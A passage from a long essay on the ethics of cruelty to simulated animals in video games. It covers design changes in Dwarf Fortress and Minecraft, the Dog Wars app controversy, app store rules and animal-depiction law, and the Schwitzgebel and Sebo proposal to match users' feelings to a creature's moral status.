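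By that reasoning, a farming game with slaughter could teach players something that Stardew Valley cannot, but only if they noticed what they were doing. A player who harpoons a whale for the first time may be appalled, but by the thirtieth she may be thinking only of the equipment she can make from it. There is too little research to say whether including slaughter or leaving it out would do more for cows.

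### The merpeople of Dwarf Fortress

In Dwarf Fortress, made by the brothers Tarn and Zach Adams under the name Bay 12 Games, the player directs a colony of dwarves in a fantasy world simulated in great detail. The bones of the game's merpeople were once extremely valuable, and players have long told a story about a farm where players trapped merpeople, drained the water so that they suffocated, and sold things made from their bones. Tarn Adams was so horrified that he sharply reduced the bones' value in the next version.

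Dwarf Fortress Wiki's *Merperson*, which describes an early version of the game, lists a value multiplier of 50 and says that the next version made merperson bones worth far less. By the time players looked back on the affair, the bones were worth no more than a cow's, according to GamesRadar+'s *As Dwarf Fortress heads to Steam, players remember the worst thing*.

It is much less certain that anyone built the farm. GamesRadar+ traced the story to a 2008 forum thread in which a player proposed an underwater funnel leading merpeople into a trap. Others suggested breeding them. Merpeople took twelve years to grow up, but players worked out that they could use the bones of babies. Dwarves also refuse to butcher sapient (thinking) creatures, so the players devised catapults that would throw the babies against walls, separating the bones without a dwarf's help.

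Every few months, people asked in the thread whether anyone had made the farm work, and the answer was always no. Sports Illustrated describes experiments with trapping and breeding as though they took place, but gives no source. The GamesRadar+ account is more convincing because it follows the thread itself. Some players may have tried parts of the scheme, such as the traps, but the farm was probably still only a plan when the price cut ended it.

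The cut would have discouraged the farm even if it had worked. Suppose an ordinary bone is worth one coin, and catching a merperson takes labour worth 100. The wiki lists six bones and a skull for each merperson. Ignoring the skull, the sums are:

| | Value of six bones | Cost of catching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 6 × 50 = 300 | 100 | Gain of 200 |
| After the cut | 6 × 1 = 6 | 100 | Loss of 94 |

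Players could still trap and kill merpeople, but they would lose money by doing so. This form of design friction withholds a reward.

When the dwarves refused to butcher merpeople, the players in the thread treated the restriction as a puzzle and looked for another way to get the bones. The price cut was harder to get around, because the bones were worth little however players got them. But it could not discourage anyone who wanted to build the farm for its own sake, and the people who kept asking about it seem to have been interested in more than money.

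The cut might also have moved some of the killing to other species. A player who needs bones can get them from livestock, which is much easier than draining part of the sea. Dwarf Fortress Wiki's *Butcher* explains that a dwarf leads a tame animal to the workshop, where it dies as soon as the dwarf steps inside. If the aim was to protect thinking creatures, the change still worked, but it did not protect livestock.

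No source seems to have a statement from Adams explaining the change. GamesRadar+ found no record of him confirming the story. Sports Illustrated says there was never an official explanation, but also claims that the scheme was too much even for Bay 12 Games. The wiki, which players write, says the cut was meant to discourage further experiments.

Adams may have thought the bones were overpriced. Before the game's 2022 Steam release, he told Game Rant that he had made trade much tighter because parts of it were unbalanced. He used to be able to buy everything on a merchant's wagon with finely cooked meals. So he does change the economy for reasons unrelated to cruelty, and bones that sell for fifty times the usual price would be an obvious thing to fix.

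Even if the popular story is true, it is weak evidence of how designers regard animals, because merpeople are half human. The wiki describes them as humanoids that can learn, cannot be tamed and sometimes carry equipment. Anyone disgusted by the farm might have been thinking of people kept as livestock. The rules about slaughter support this reading, because killing tame animals doesn't change the price of their bones. Most dwarves don't mind the work, though it makes some unhappy and a few satisfied.

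Cats are a clearer example of the developers protecting animals. After the developers added taverns to the game, cats began dying in large numbers. Sports Illustrated explains that drunken dwarves spilled beer and wine, and the cats walked through it and poisoned themselves by licking their fur. The program had overestimated how much alcohol they swallowed, and the developers corrected the mistake. No player had set out to hurt the cats, and their deaths also left fortresses open to rats, so the developers had good reason to fix the error apart from any concern for the cats.

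### The designers' reasons

The reasons behind these changes fall into several kinds, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Kind of reason | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting real animals | Parrots in Minecraft | Bergensten's own email |
| Protecting children | Parrots in Minecraft | Bergensten hoped for a good influence on children |
| Tone | No butchering in Stardew Valley | Barone's reported aim |
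| The designer's own discomfort | Merpeople's bones | A popular story that Adams is not known to have confirmed |
| Balance or fixing errors | Cats, and perhaps merpeople's bones | Clear for the cats, a guess for the bones |
| Sales, ratings or publicity | Possibly the parrots | No designer gave this reason |
| The creature's own welfare | None of these changes | No designer gave this reason |

The first two are hard to separate in the case of the parrots. Bergensten wrote about children's behaviour, which would have been harmful because of what it did to birds. A child whose cookie killed the family parrot would also have been very upset. Game Developer, a trade publication, treated the episode as an example of a developer thinking about how its work affects players. Mojang also had a commercial reason to act, since the most popular post in its forum's history accused it of endangering pets.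 Bergensten's explanation could still be true, because a company can want to protect parrots as well as its reputation.

Neither Bergensten's email nor the account of Barone's decision mentions the welfare of the simulated animals, and Adams's motive is unknown. Three games are far too few to show that no designer has ever acted for that reason. The changes are also what one would expect from designers with other concerns. A designer worried about simulated parrots could have left the cookies alone, and one worried that merpeople suffered would have had more reason to stop them from suffocating than to lower the price of their bones. Leaving butchering out of Stardew Valley fits either motive, since it would protect a cow that could feel.

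*Animal ethics in digital games* (Jiwandono and Purwandi, 2020) argues that putting animals in games serves human interests more than those of animals. It distinguishes three ways games portray animals: as things to exploit, as creatures to use humanely, and as beings with value of their own. Stardew Valley falls between the last two, since players keep cows for milk but cannot kill them. The paper is about how games portray animals, and a game could portray a cow as valuable in herself even if its designer knew that the cow on the screen felt nothing.

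### Unequal treatment of species

All three games protect some creatures but let players harm others. Minecraft's developers worried that cookies could harm parrots, yet players can breed and slaughter hundreds of pigs. Stardew Valley doesn't let players slaughter cows, though they can catch fish. In Dwarf Fortress, merpeople's bones lost their value, but players can still have cows butchered.

Whether this is inconsistent depends on the reason for the protection. Mojang acted because chocolate is dangerous to real parrots. Killing a simulated pig doesn't teach players to feed real pigs something harmful, so it makes sense to treat the two cases differently. Bergensten's general aim is harder to limit to parrots. If Minecraft should have a good influence on children, and if Coghlan and Sparrow are right that games can make people more indifferent to animals, then the treatment of pigs matters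 too. Mojang could answer that the danger from chocolate was specific and easy to remove, while the danger from killing pigs is speculative and removing it would change how players get food. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it doesn't show that the pigs' treatment is harmless.

Barone's reason also explains why he treated fish differently. Players name their cows and visit them every day, but they usually meet a fish only when they catch it, so killing a cow would disturb the mood of the farm far more than landing a trout. The rule is consistent as a matter of tone, but it would be a bad way to teach respect for animals, because fish are among the animals whose suffering people most easily ignore.

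Dwarf Fortress's developers draw the line at the ability to think, as many people do in real life, but they have not prevented every kind of cruelty to creatures that can think. Sports Illustrated describes players who shut dwarf children in rooms where dogs mauled each other to death, hoping to toughen the children, and it mentions no patch that stopped this. The dwarf children are as sapient as merpeople, and the dogs die too. If cruelty alone had prompted the developers to change the game, the dog rooms would seem at least as urgent as a merpeople farm that nobody is known to have built.

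### What players lose

A limit on harm takes something away from players, and how much that matters depends on the game. Few people play Stardew Valley to slaughter animals, and those who want to can find other games. Dwarf Fortress players expect to be free to try almost anything the simulated world would allow. Lowering the price of a bone suits that kind of game because players can still kill creatures for their bones but earn less from it.

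The rules against butchering thinking creatures are stricter, and some players object to them. When a Dwarf Fortress player controls a single adventurer, the meat of a thinking creature is unusable even if the adventurer's people would see nothing wrong with eating it. The wiki lists this as a bug. The complaint is reasonable, since the game simulates societies with different moral codes but imposes one rule on all of them.

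Letting players do harm can also be valuable because of how they feel afterwards. The Cosmos article opens with the author's child, who bred hundreds of pigs in Minecraft, suddenly killed them all, and then confessed in distress. If the pigs had been invulnerable, the child would have had no remorse to learn from. This is one family's story, and another child might have felt nothing, but it counts against the idea that children's games should always make cruelty impossible.

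Woolbright's son had a different experience. Taming a dog in Minecraft is hard for a small child, because he must first get a bone from a skeleton that can kill him, and the dog may not accept him at once. Her son succeeded, the dog later died fighting beside him, and he still talks about it. The dog probably mattered to him largely because he had worked to tame it. Requiring similar effort could make players more careful with their animals, as Barone hoped naming them would, without making the animals invulnerable. But the boy did not choose to harm his dog, and an invulnerable one would have spared him the loss.

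Players who dislike a game's rules can sometimes change them. PETA has its own Minecraft server, which Cosmos describes as an "animal utopia". In Dwarf Fortress, players can use an unofficial tool called DFHack to butcher thinking creatures such as merpeople, which the ordinary rules prevent. Tarn Adams told Game Rant that he and his brother had supported the people who make such tools and would continue to do so.

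## The Dog Wars app, store rules and the law

Mojang changed its parrots' food after players complained, but when a developer refuses to change a game, critics can appeal to the store that distributes it or to the government. In April 2011, critics of a free game called Dog Wars appealed to Google, which ran the Android Market (now Google Play).

### What happened to Dog Wars

Dog Wars players fed and trained a virtual pit bull, injected it with steroids to make it aggressive and fought it against other players' dogs online, according to PhoneArena's *Petition spreads trying to get Dog Wars removed from the Android Market*. The developer, Kage Games, boasted in its store description that the iPhone's App Store would never carry the game. Time's *Hey Google, Ditch the Android OS Dogfighting App* reports that Kage Games also defended it there as "just a video game", compared it with Angry Birds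 and Call of Duty, and pointed out the listing's "high maturity" label.

More than 40,000 people signed a petition against the game. The Humane Society, other animal charities and the head of the Los Angeles police union also wanted it removed, as did Michael Vick, an American football player who had gone to prison for his part in a dogfighting ring. Vick and the Humane Society's president, Wayne Pacelle, said that would-be dogfighters could use the game as a virtual training ground, according to WHYY's *Vick, Humane Society say Google app glorifies dogfighting*. They argued that it taught standard methods of conditioning dogs for organised fights. Kage Games toned down the game's description and appealed to free speech, as Android Central's *Michael Vick weighs in on Dog Wars Android app* reports.

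By 27 April the game had disappeared from the store. Miller (2011), in *Dogfighting App Pulled From Android Market*, thought the protests were the likely cause. Pocket Gamer's *Banned dogfighting game sneaks back onto the Android Market* instead attributes the removal to copyright infringement, as does Battista's *They're Ba-a-ack! "Dog Wars" App Returns as "KG Dogfighting"*, written for one of the charities that had campaigned against the game. About a week later the game returned as KG Dogfighting, with the same blood-spattered lettering. The copyright explanation is more convincing, because a store that had removed a game for its dogfighting would be unlikely to readmit it with "Dogfighting" in the title.

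PhoneArena's *Android Market gets its dog fighting app back* dates the game's return to a few months later, so it may have disappeared from the store a second time. It was certainly on sale on 30 August, when two Los Angeles Times opinion writers disagreed about it. Jon Healey argued that Google shouldn't censor it. A colleague replied in *Dogfighting video game deserves to die* (2011) that the game was despicable, though the company had a First Amendment right to sell it.

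The right to free speech protects Kage Games from the government but doesn't oblige Google to carry any app. In Bitmob's *Dog Wars* (2011), the editor accepted this and called the game disgusting, but still wanted Google to keep it because he thought free speech was a good rule for companies to adopt voluntarily. Removing the game would also have done fairly little to limit access, since Android users could install apps from outside the store.

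The training-ground argument, like the complaint about Minecraft's parrots, concerns something specific that a player might copy. It is less persuasive than that complaint because tapping a steroid button teaches a player very little about preparing a dog for a fight. The police union's worry that the game might interest gangs in dogfighting is harder to dismiss, but nobody produced evidence for it.

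A later petition, *Tell Android to Block Dog Fighting App*, claims that one player's tips video included photographs of dogs from known fighting bloodlines and puppies for sale. If that is true, the game was helping real dogfighters find one another, which is a more direct danger than any effect on players' attitudes. The obvious response to an advert for fighting dogs is to report the seller, though removing the game would also have closed off one way for them to meet.

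### Store rules and hunting games

According to the same petition, the Android Market had no specific rule on animal cruelty in 2011, only a general one against promoting dangerous and illegal activities. The rules of both big app stores now mention animals.

Section 1.1.2 of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* lists "Realistic portrayals of people or animals being killed, maimed, tortured, or abused" as objectionable content, along with content that encourages violence. It falls under a general ban on material that is offensive, upsetting, intended to disgust or "just plain creepy". Apple explains that people want to feel confident that an app won't upset them, so the rule is meant to protect users.

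Apple clearly doesn't read the guideline literally. A literal reading would exclude any hunting game with a realistic deer and most war games, yet elsewhere in the guidelines Apple tells developers of violent games to choose store pictures without a gruesome death or a gun pointed at a specific character. Whether a hunting game is accepted therefore depends on a reviewer's judgment of what counts as realistic and what goes too far. Apple acknowledges this by borrowing a Supreme Court justice's remark that he would know it when he saw it.

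Google Play's *Inappropriate Content* policy prohibits gratuitous violence, including graphic depictions of realistic violence to "any person or animal". It generally allows fictional violence in games, "such as cartoons, hunting or fishing", so shooting a simulated deer is usually acceptable.

It is less clear what Google would do with Dog Wars today. The game's violence was fictional, which counts in its favour, but dogfighting, unlike hunting and fishing, is a crime throughout the United States. A reviewer who allowed deer-hunting games but refused Dog Wars would be following what society already accepts, which would not reassure Coghlan and Sparrow.

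Google's advertising business has a more specific rule. Its *Animal cruelty* policy, which applies to publishers who carry Google adverts, bars content that promotes cruelty to animals for entertainment and names cock and dog fighting. Whether a game "promotes" cruelty is open to argument. If Google applied the rule to a game, the developer could lose the advertising income but keep the game in the store. For a free game, that would penalise the developer, but players would notice no difference unless the developer abandoned the game.

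### Age ratings

Rating boards such as PEGI in Europe and the ESRB in North America advise buyers on the age for which a game is suitable, but an age rating does not change what a player can do to an animal in the game. Kage Games cited its "high maturity" label as a defence against objections to the dogfights. The label addresses the concern that children might stumble on the game, but not the concern that adults may learn from it.

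The ESRB rated Far Cry 6, a 2021 shooter with a cockfighting minigame, M for Mature, according to TechSpot. The cockfighting probably made little difference to that rating, since players spend most of the game shooting people. More generally, if a game's violence toward humans already earns it a high rating, adding cruelty to animals may not change the rating, and buyers concerned only about the animals can't learn of the cruelty from a single age label.

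### United States v. Stevens

American law on depictions of animal cruelty began with videos of real animals. In 1999 Congress passed a statute, 18 U.S.C. § 48, aimed mainly at "crush videos", in which people torture and kill small animals for viewers with a sexual fetish. The participants usually hid their faces, so prosecutors could rarely charge anyone with the cruelty itself. Congress made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain, punishable by up to five years in prison.

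The statute covered any depiction in which "a living animal is intentionally maimed, mutilated, tortured, wounded, or killed". The act also had to be illegal where somebody made, sold or possessed the depiction. The statute exempted works of serious religious, political, scientific, educational, journalistic, historical or artistic value.

Robert Stevens sold videos of pit bulls fighting and attacking other animals. A jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction, and in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the statute he was convicted under was unconstitutional.

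The government argued that depictions of animal cruelty deserved no constitutional protection because they had so little value compared with the harm they did to society. Chief Justice John Roberts called that test "startling and dangerous". He wrote that First Amendment protection does not depend on whether a court finds the speech worth having. He accepted that American laws against animal cruelty date back to the colonies, but found no similar tradition of banning depictions of it.

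The court then asked whether the statute was overbroad, meaning that a substantial number of its applications would be unconstitutional, judged against its legitimate ones. Roberts first worked out what the law covered. He pointed out that "wounded" and "killed" do not imply cruelty, and that a killing might be illegal for reasons unrelated to cruelty, such as the lack of a hunting licence. Because hunting was unlawful in Washington, D.C., a shop there could commit a crime by selling a magazine that showed a legal deer hunt in another state.

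Hunting magazines alone sold about $135 million worth of copies a year, compared with about $1 million for crush videos, judging by the government's figures. The justices struck down the statute because the hunting material was lawful speech and vastly outnumbered the intended targets. They left open whether a law limited to crush videos or other extreme cruelty would be constitutional.

Justice Samuel Alito, the lone dissenter, thought the court's concern about hunting was unfounded. He would have read the statute as covering only depictions of acts that break cruelty laws, nearly all of which exempt hunting. He also compared crush videos to child pornography, which the court had earlier placed outside the First Amendment because making it requires the abuse of a child. He argued that a crush video likewise records a crime committed in order to sell the recording.

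That argument does not support a ban on simulated cruelty, because a programmer can make a dogfighting game without hurting a dog. Alito noted that the 1999 statute "does not apply to verbal descriptions or to simulations". His dissent does not bind other courts, but this reading fits the statute's requirement of a living animal. Lawmakers who wanted to ban games like Dog Wars would therefore need a different justification, and after Stevens they could not simply argue that such games are worthless. In June 2011, while people were still arguing about Kage Games, the Supreme Court also struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors.

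### The statute that replaced it

Congress passed a narrower version in December 2010, the U.S. Code's *Animal crush videos* (2010), which covered only videos and images of "actual conduct" involving living animals. Congress rewrote the section in November 2019 to also prohibit the cruelty itself when it affects interstate commerce or happens in certain federal territory.

The version in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2021) defines "animal crushing" as actual conduct in which someone purposely crushes, burns, drowns, suffocates, impales or otherwise seriously injures a living mammal, bird, reptile or amphibian. A video is illegal only if it depicts such conduct and is obscene. The maximum sentence is seven years. Hunting, fishing, slaughter for food, pest control and medical research are exempt, which removes the problem for which the first statute was struck down.

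This law does not cover a wholly simulated dog, however realistic it looks. The definition of a video includes any "electronic image", but the image must show actual conduct involving a living animal. Most game violence would also not meet the obscenity requirement, since obscenity in American law concerns sex.

For the same reason, the new statute probably wouldn't cover Stevens's own videos, even though real dogs fought in them. Federal law punishes dogfighting separately. An adult who takes a child under 16 to a fight can go to prison for three years, but neither provision makes it an offence to give the child a game about dogfighting.

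Congress explained that the trade in crush videos creates demand for the torture they show. Buying a video pays someone to hurt another animal, so punishing sellers protects real animals as well as enforcing decency. Buying a simulated dogfight pays for programming, which doesn't require hurting an animal.

### Britain and Switzerland

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, in the part headed *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, defines content harmful to children to include depictions of real or realistic serious violence against an animal and realistic depictions of serious violence against "a fictional creature". A simulated dog could come under the first description and a Norn under the second.

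Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explains in its *Guidance on content harmful to children* that the Act applies to search services and services where users share material. These duties therefore apply to a video site that shows children a clip of someone torturing a game dog, not to the shop that sells the game. The clip from Grand Theft Auto VI might still fall outside them, because a single kick that leaves a dog limping may not count as serious violence.

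The rules on illegal content are closer to the American statute because they rely on an offence in the Animal Welfare Act, which concerns real animals. Ofcom's *Illegal harms further consultation torture and animal cruelty* notes that much online cruelty would fall outside that offence, so the regulator proposed using a communications offence as well. Where the Online Safety Act clearly covers fictional creatures, it does so to protect children who might see them hurt.

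In Switzerland, the answer could differ even for adults. Article 135 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for making, selling or possessing portrayals of extreme violence toward adults or animals, if the portrayal seriously offends human dignity and has no reasonable cultural or scientific grounds. The article covers portrayals in general and, unlike the American law, does not require a living animal. However, its English translation mentions "simulated" cruelty only where the victims are minors, so one could infer that violence against animals must be real.

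Swiss politicians have treated the article as relevant to games. When members of parliament sought a ban on selling violent games to young people, the government replied that the legal basis for banning depictions of cruel violence already existed, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Parlamentarische Versuche, sogenannte Killerspiele zu verbieten*. A stricter proposal would have banned games in which cruelty to people or humanlike beings helps the player succeed, but did not mention animals. German criminal law makes a similar distinction, so in principle it might cover the suffocation of a merperson but not of a dog.

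A Swiss prosecution over a simulated dogfight seems possible but unlikely. Jugend und Medien, a Swiss programme on young people and media, reports that authorities apply the criminal law on violent depictions only in extreme cases, and that enforcement varies between cantons. Prosecutors would also have to show that hurting a simulated dog seriously offends human dignity, which would be hard to do for a game with crude graphics.

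### PETA's appeals to publishers

PETA can ask for changes that no store or court would require. It had often criticised other games before its playful protest over Grand Theft Auto VI. In 2020 it objected to the fishing and insect-catching in *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, a gentle game about living on an island, but praised the friendships with animals. It also defended Tom Nook, the raccoon dog who runs the island's business, because people kill real raccoon dogs for their fur. GameByte's account of the episode, *PETA Is Urging Ubisoft To Replace Cockfighting Game In Far Cry 6*, mentions no change by the publisher, Nintendo.

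On 7 October 2021, the day Ubisoft released Far Cry 6, PETA's Latino branch asked the company to replace the game's cockfighting minigame with one that "doesn't glorify cruelty". PETA (2021) described the sharp spurs that people fit to real roosters and the fatal wounds these cause. It objected to making a real blood sport look like fun, and did not claim that the roosters in the game were harmed.

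Ubisoft replied that the game was fiction set on an invented Caribbean island, and that its side activities drew on various Latin American cultures. GameByte expected no change to the game. Ubisoft's reply explains why the game includes cockfighting, but not why it has to be an entertaining contest in the style of *Mortal Kombat*. Ubisoft could have shown islanders holding cockfights without asking the player to win one.

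PETA, too, weakens its case by saying that society today is strongly opposed to making animals fight to the death. If so, Coghlan and Sparrow's reasoning suggests that a cockfighting game is less likely to do harm than a fishing game, because cockfighting violates a strong norm. But opposition was far from universal. The Supreme Court noted in Stevens that cockfighting had been legal in Louisiana until 2008 and was still legal in Puerto Rico in 2010. PETA's complaint would be stronger for players in places where the sport still had a following.

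Other critics asked why anyone would single out roosters in a game full of gunfire. GameByte answered that roosters, unlike human fighters, can't choose to fight. That answer works for a boxing game, but the soldiers players shoot in Far Cry 6 haven't agreed to be shot either. A better distinction is that cockfights are staged for amusement, and the minigame invites the player to enjoy them much as a real spectator would.

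### Whom the rules protect

The measures differ in whether they reach simulated animals at all, and in whose interests they serve.

| Measure | Does it reach a simulated animal? | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's guideline 1.1.2 | Yes, if the portrayal is realistic and a reviewer objects | Viewers |
| Google Play's violence policy | Yes, but it generally allows fictional hunting and fishing | Viewers, and potential victims of dangerous acts |
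| Age ratings | Yes, as part of a game's violence | Children, and buyers who want a warning |
| 18 U.S.C. § 48 | No | Real animals |
| Britain's rules on content harmful to children | Yes, including fictional creatures | Children |
| Article 135 in Switzerland | Uncertain | Human dignity |
| PETA's requests | Yes | Real animals |

None of them protects the simulated creature for its own sake. That is reasonable for Dog Wars, since there was no good reason to think its pit bulls could feel, but it would be a serious gap if someone built an emulated dog that could. Suppose its owner tormented it on a private computer with the screen switched off. Apple and Google would have no portrayal to judge, no child would see anything harmful, and an American prosecutor would have to persuade a court that software is a living mammal. Sandberg's rule would forbid the torment even if nobody was watching,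 because the emulation was copied from a real dog.

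## A proposal to match a creature's reactions to its moral status

App stores and lawmakers judge a simulated animal largely by how its suffering looks. This can mislead them, because a scripted dog can cry like a real one and a creature that could feel pain might show no sign of it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) argue in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* that designers should make artificial entities so that users' emotional reactions fit the entities' actual capacities and moral status.

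Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, first suggested the policy in 2015 with Mara Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* had already argued that makers should build and market robots as slaves, not companions, so that nobody mistakes them for friends. Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2023) accepts this for present machines and adds that if a machine ever does matter morally, its makers should not give it a form that encourages people to delete it without a thought.

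### Too much feeling, too little, or the wrong kind

A design can break the policy in three ways. It overshoots if users respond to a creature as though it could feel more, or mattered more, than it does, and undershoots if they respond as though it mattered less. It hits the wrong target if it prompts the wrong kind of emotion in users, for example when a creature in agony seems to be laughing.

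Schwitzgebel and Sebo care about these errors mainly because feelings lead to actions. A parent who overshoots might buy luxury features for a chatbot with money that should have paid for a child's emergency dental care. Their example of undershooting is a machine in a bland box that has a fully human mind and longs to live, but can display only "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N". Many people might press Y to raise their salary from $100,000 to $110,000, though few would kill a pleading child for the same raise.

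People already misread real animals. Some find the laboured breathing of flat-faced dogs cute, although the dogs are struggling for air. A game could produce the same mistake if a creature's fear looked like dancing, because a kind player would keep frightening the creature in the belief that this made it happy.

### A whimpering dog, a learning creature and a plain dot

To apply the policy, a designer has to work out what her creature can feel, find out how users react to it, and compare the two. If they don't match, she must decide which to change.

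A scripted dog that feels nothing may whimper so convincingly that players think it is in pain. The design then overshoots, because players react more strongly than the dog's moral status warrants. The designer could restore the match by making the dog able to suffer, but that would be perverse. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a Grand Theft Auto 8, released in 2050, whose thousands of characters feel nothing but seem to suffer when players stab them. Making those characters able to suffer would create thousands of victims in every copy of the game.

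Under the policy, the designer should make the dog's whimper shorter, quieter or less lifelike. The policy gives her no reason to make the dog invulnerable, because players who cannot hurt it may still believe that it has feelings.

Softening the whimper could do harm. Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, warn that adjusting how sentient a system seems could lead people to mistreat it, and that the habit could spread to how they treat people and animals. But Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that a convincing whimper could be dangerous too, because players who know the dog feels nothing practice suppressing their pity. Both fears are plausible, and Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* describes the research on cruelty to robots as too limited to give a solid answer.

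The second creature is a more advanced Norn. It learns to fear particular places and people, it plans a few steps ahead, and experts disagree about whether it feels anything. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) argues that artificial life could come to deserve the kind of concern we give to vertebrates, and that its moral status would not be lower because we created it. But nobody knows whether this creature has reached that point, so the designer has no agreed status to match.

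Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that she leave the user uncertain. If experts think the creature probably has goals but probably doesn't feel, it should appear to have goals but not feelings. She would let it back away from a player who has hurt it, because it learned that behaviour itself, but she would remove a recorded sob that she had added for effect.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo also suggest giving a creature more features such as a face and a voice the more likely it is to matter morally. This is hard to combine with their advice not to let users settle confidently on a middling status, because a face is a poor way to convey a probability. Suppose experts see a one-in-ten chance that a creature feels pain as intensely as a dog does, and a nine-in-ten chance that it feels none. If the designer makes it a tenth as expressive as a dog, players will probably conclude that it feels a little pain,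 when it actually feels either none or a great deal.

The third creature is an accurate brain emulation of an insect, which nobody can yet make. The user sees only a dot that drifts around and disappears when clicked. If insects can feel, users who click the dots away for fun are undershooting. The game designer Richard Bartle, quoted in Mind Matters (2022), holds that we must treat free-thinking characters as such "regardless of how they might appear to an external observer". His point about appearances also applies to insects, though they are hardly free-thinking.

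Under the policy, the designer should make users care more about the dot. She could give it a body and show it feeding, cleaning itself and favouring an injured leg. A puppy's face would win more sympathy, but users might then think it wanted company and stroking. Even a perfect picture of a fly may not be enough, since many people swat real flies without hesitation.

This raises the question of whether to change the creature or the users' attitudes. Schwitzgebel and Sebo draw an analogy to a society that looks down on left-handed people, which should fight the prejudice rather than make left-handers pretend to be right-handed. But because prejudices change slowly, the two would for now give the creature both familiar and strange features. The familiar features would lead users to feel some concern for it, and the strange ones would remind them that its needs may differ from theirs. Schwitzgebel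 and Sebo admit that users might just find the mixture creepy.

### Whether games are exempt

Schwitzgebel and Sebo exempt fiction and role-play from the policy, since fiction works by making people feel for beings that do not exist. People weep over the animated film *Grave of the Fireflies* and mourn characters in the role-playing game *Baldur's Gate 3*. This can be healthy as long as the feelings stay within the story and people return to their ordinary attitudes when they stop watching or playing. Schwitzgebel and Sebo even accept that some characters need to scream and bleed when they die.

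Their imaginary Grand Theft Auto 8 is also a game, but its players wrongly perceive the characters as suffering. The exemption therefore has to depend on what players believe and how they behave after they stop playing, and a product does not qualify just because it is called a game.

*Grand Theft Auto VI* would probably satisfy the policy for most players, because they would keep their feelings for its animals within the game. A player who reloads to bring back a French bulldog is sorry about something in a story and doesn't act as if a real dog were hurt. The policy gives Rockstar little reason to soften the dog's whimper for such players. The players who sent death threats to AntiNorn did not meet this standard, because they acted on their feelings for the Norns outside the game, against a person. *Creatures* could thus satisfy the policy for one player and violate it for another.

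The exemption is harder to apply to a virtual pet than to a film, because a film ends, while a pet that calls for food every morning becomes part of its owner's daily routine. A young child also may not know that the pet is fictional.

If the emulated insect can feel, the exemption does not cover it either, because pretending to be an exterminator does not reduce the harm of killing it.

### Users' freedom and the worse mistake

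An adult might know that a virtual puppy feels nothing and still want one that can make him grieve. Schwitzgebel and Sebo take this preference seriously, since free societies let adults smoke cigars and eat a whole packet of biscuits. They suggest that a state might let companies sell clearly labelled but emotionally misleading products to adults, but not to children. People could still criticise the companies that make these products.

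A ban on sales to children seems too strict for most virtual pets. Children love teddy bears without harm, and Schwitzgebel's post accepts such attachment. He does not object to buying clothes for an interactive bear, but he would not want its owner to pay for the equivalent of a $4,000 cancer treatment for a dog. A virtual puppy would be more objectionable if it cried until a child paid to feed it, because the company would profit from the child's mistake.

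A label may also not change how people feel. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a machine with an expressive face and a notice that it is not sentient. Users may believe the notice and still respond to the face, or they may start to doubt the notice.

A reader of the 2023 post, chinaphil, questioned whether an exact match is the right aim. He argued that spending too much on an unfeeling machine is no worse than spending too much on a car, whereas neglecting a machine that suffers could be a serious wrong. If so, designers should make people care a bit more than the evidence warrants. Schwitzgebel replied that people might sacrifice human interests for machines, and that companies already have an incentive to deepen attachment to sell subscriptions. He conceded that people are probably too unresponsive in general, and that it might make sense to compensate for this.

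Schwitzgebel and Sebo distinguish two kinds of compensation. If users usually care too little about insects, a designer can make an insect slightly more appealing to correct for that bias, as a sniper aims to one side to allow for the wind. She is still trying to produce an accurate reaction. If she exaggerates its appeal because caring too little would do more damage than caring too much, she is trying to produce an inaccurate reaction, which is arguably deception. Schwitzgebel and Sebo leave open whether that is ever justified.

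### Criticism of the policy

Published criticism has so far been brief, perhaps because Schwitzgebel's university page lists the paper as a draft. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the risks of human-like software, objects that the policy assumes someone can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. The suggestion to design for uncertainty partly answers this objection, but a designer still needs to know roughly how uncertain to make users.

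The survey recommends that, while moral status is uncertain, designers avoid interfaces that encourage people to infer sentience from human-like behaviour. This is sensible for a chatbot trained on what people write about their feelings. Applied to the emulated insect, the same advice would favour showing it as a plain dot, the design most likely to lead users to kill it.

A more radical objection is that there is no fixed status to match. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) hold that moral standing arises from relationships rather than fixed attributes. On that view, a whimper that strengthens a player's bond with a scripted dog cannot simply be treated as exceeding the dog's status. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) supports a relational view with an experiment on 1,163 people, whose moral concern for artificial beings depended on cues such as a physical body and emotional expression. But Schwitzgebel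 and Sebo can accept this finding about what makes people care, since they worry that such cues can make people care about the wrong things.

Other critics think that concern for machines is misplaced. Replying to Schwitzgebel's announcement of the paper (2025), a reader, Paul D. Van Pelt, wrote that AI is a tool and that empathy properly belongs to other humans. A response to Bartle in Mind Matters raised the concern that people have limited time and energy, so caring about game characters would leave less for actual humans. For present games, this argument mostly supports the policy, half of which is to discourage wasting concern on unfeeling characters. The disagreement is about future creatures that might feel, and the critics need a reason to think that such creatures are impossible or don't matter.

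### Whitby's call for professional rules

The policy concerns how a creature appears and leaves open what people may do to it. Blay Whitby, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had asked about that earlier. Whitby (2008), in *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot*, pointed to research showing that people can become very abusive toward computers and robots, particularly human-like ones, and asked designers to take a position on three questions:

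- Is it acceptable to treat artefacts in ways that would be wrong if we treated humans like that?
- If it is, how much violent or sexual abuse of an artificial agent should we allow before we censure the abuser?
- Is it ethical for designers to try to "design out" abusive behaviour?

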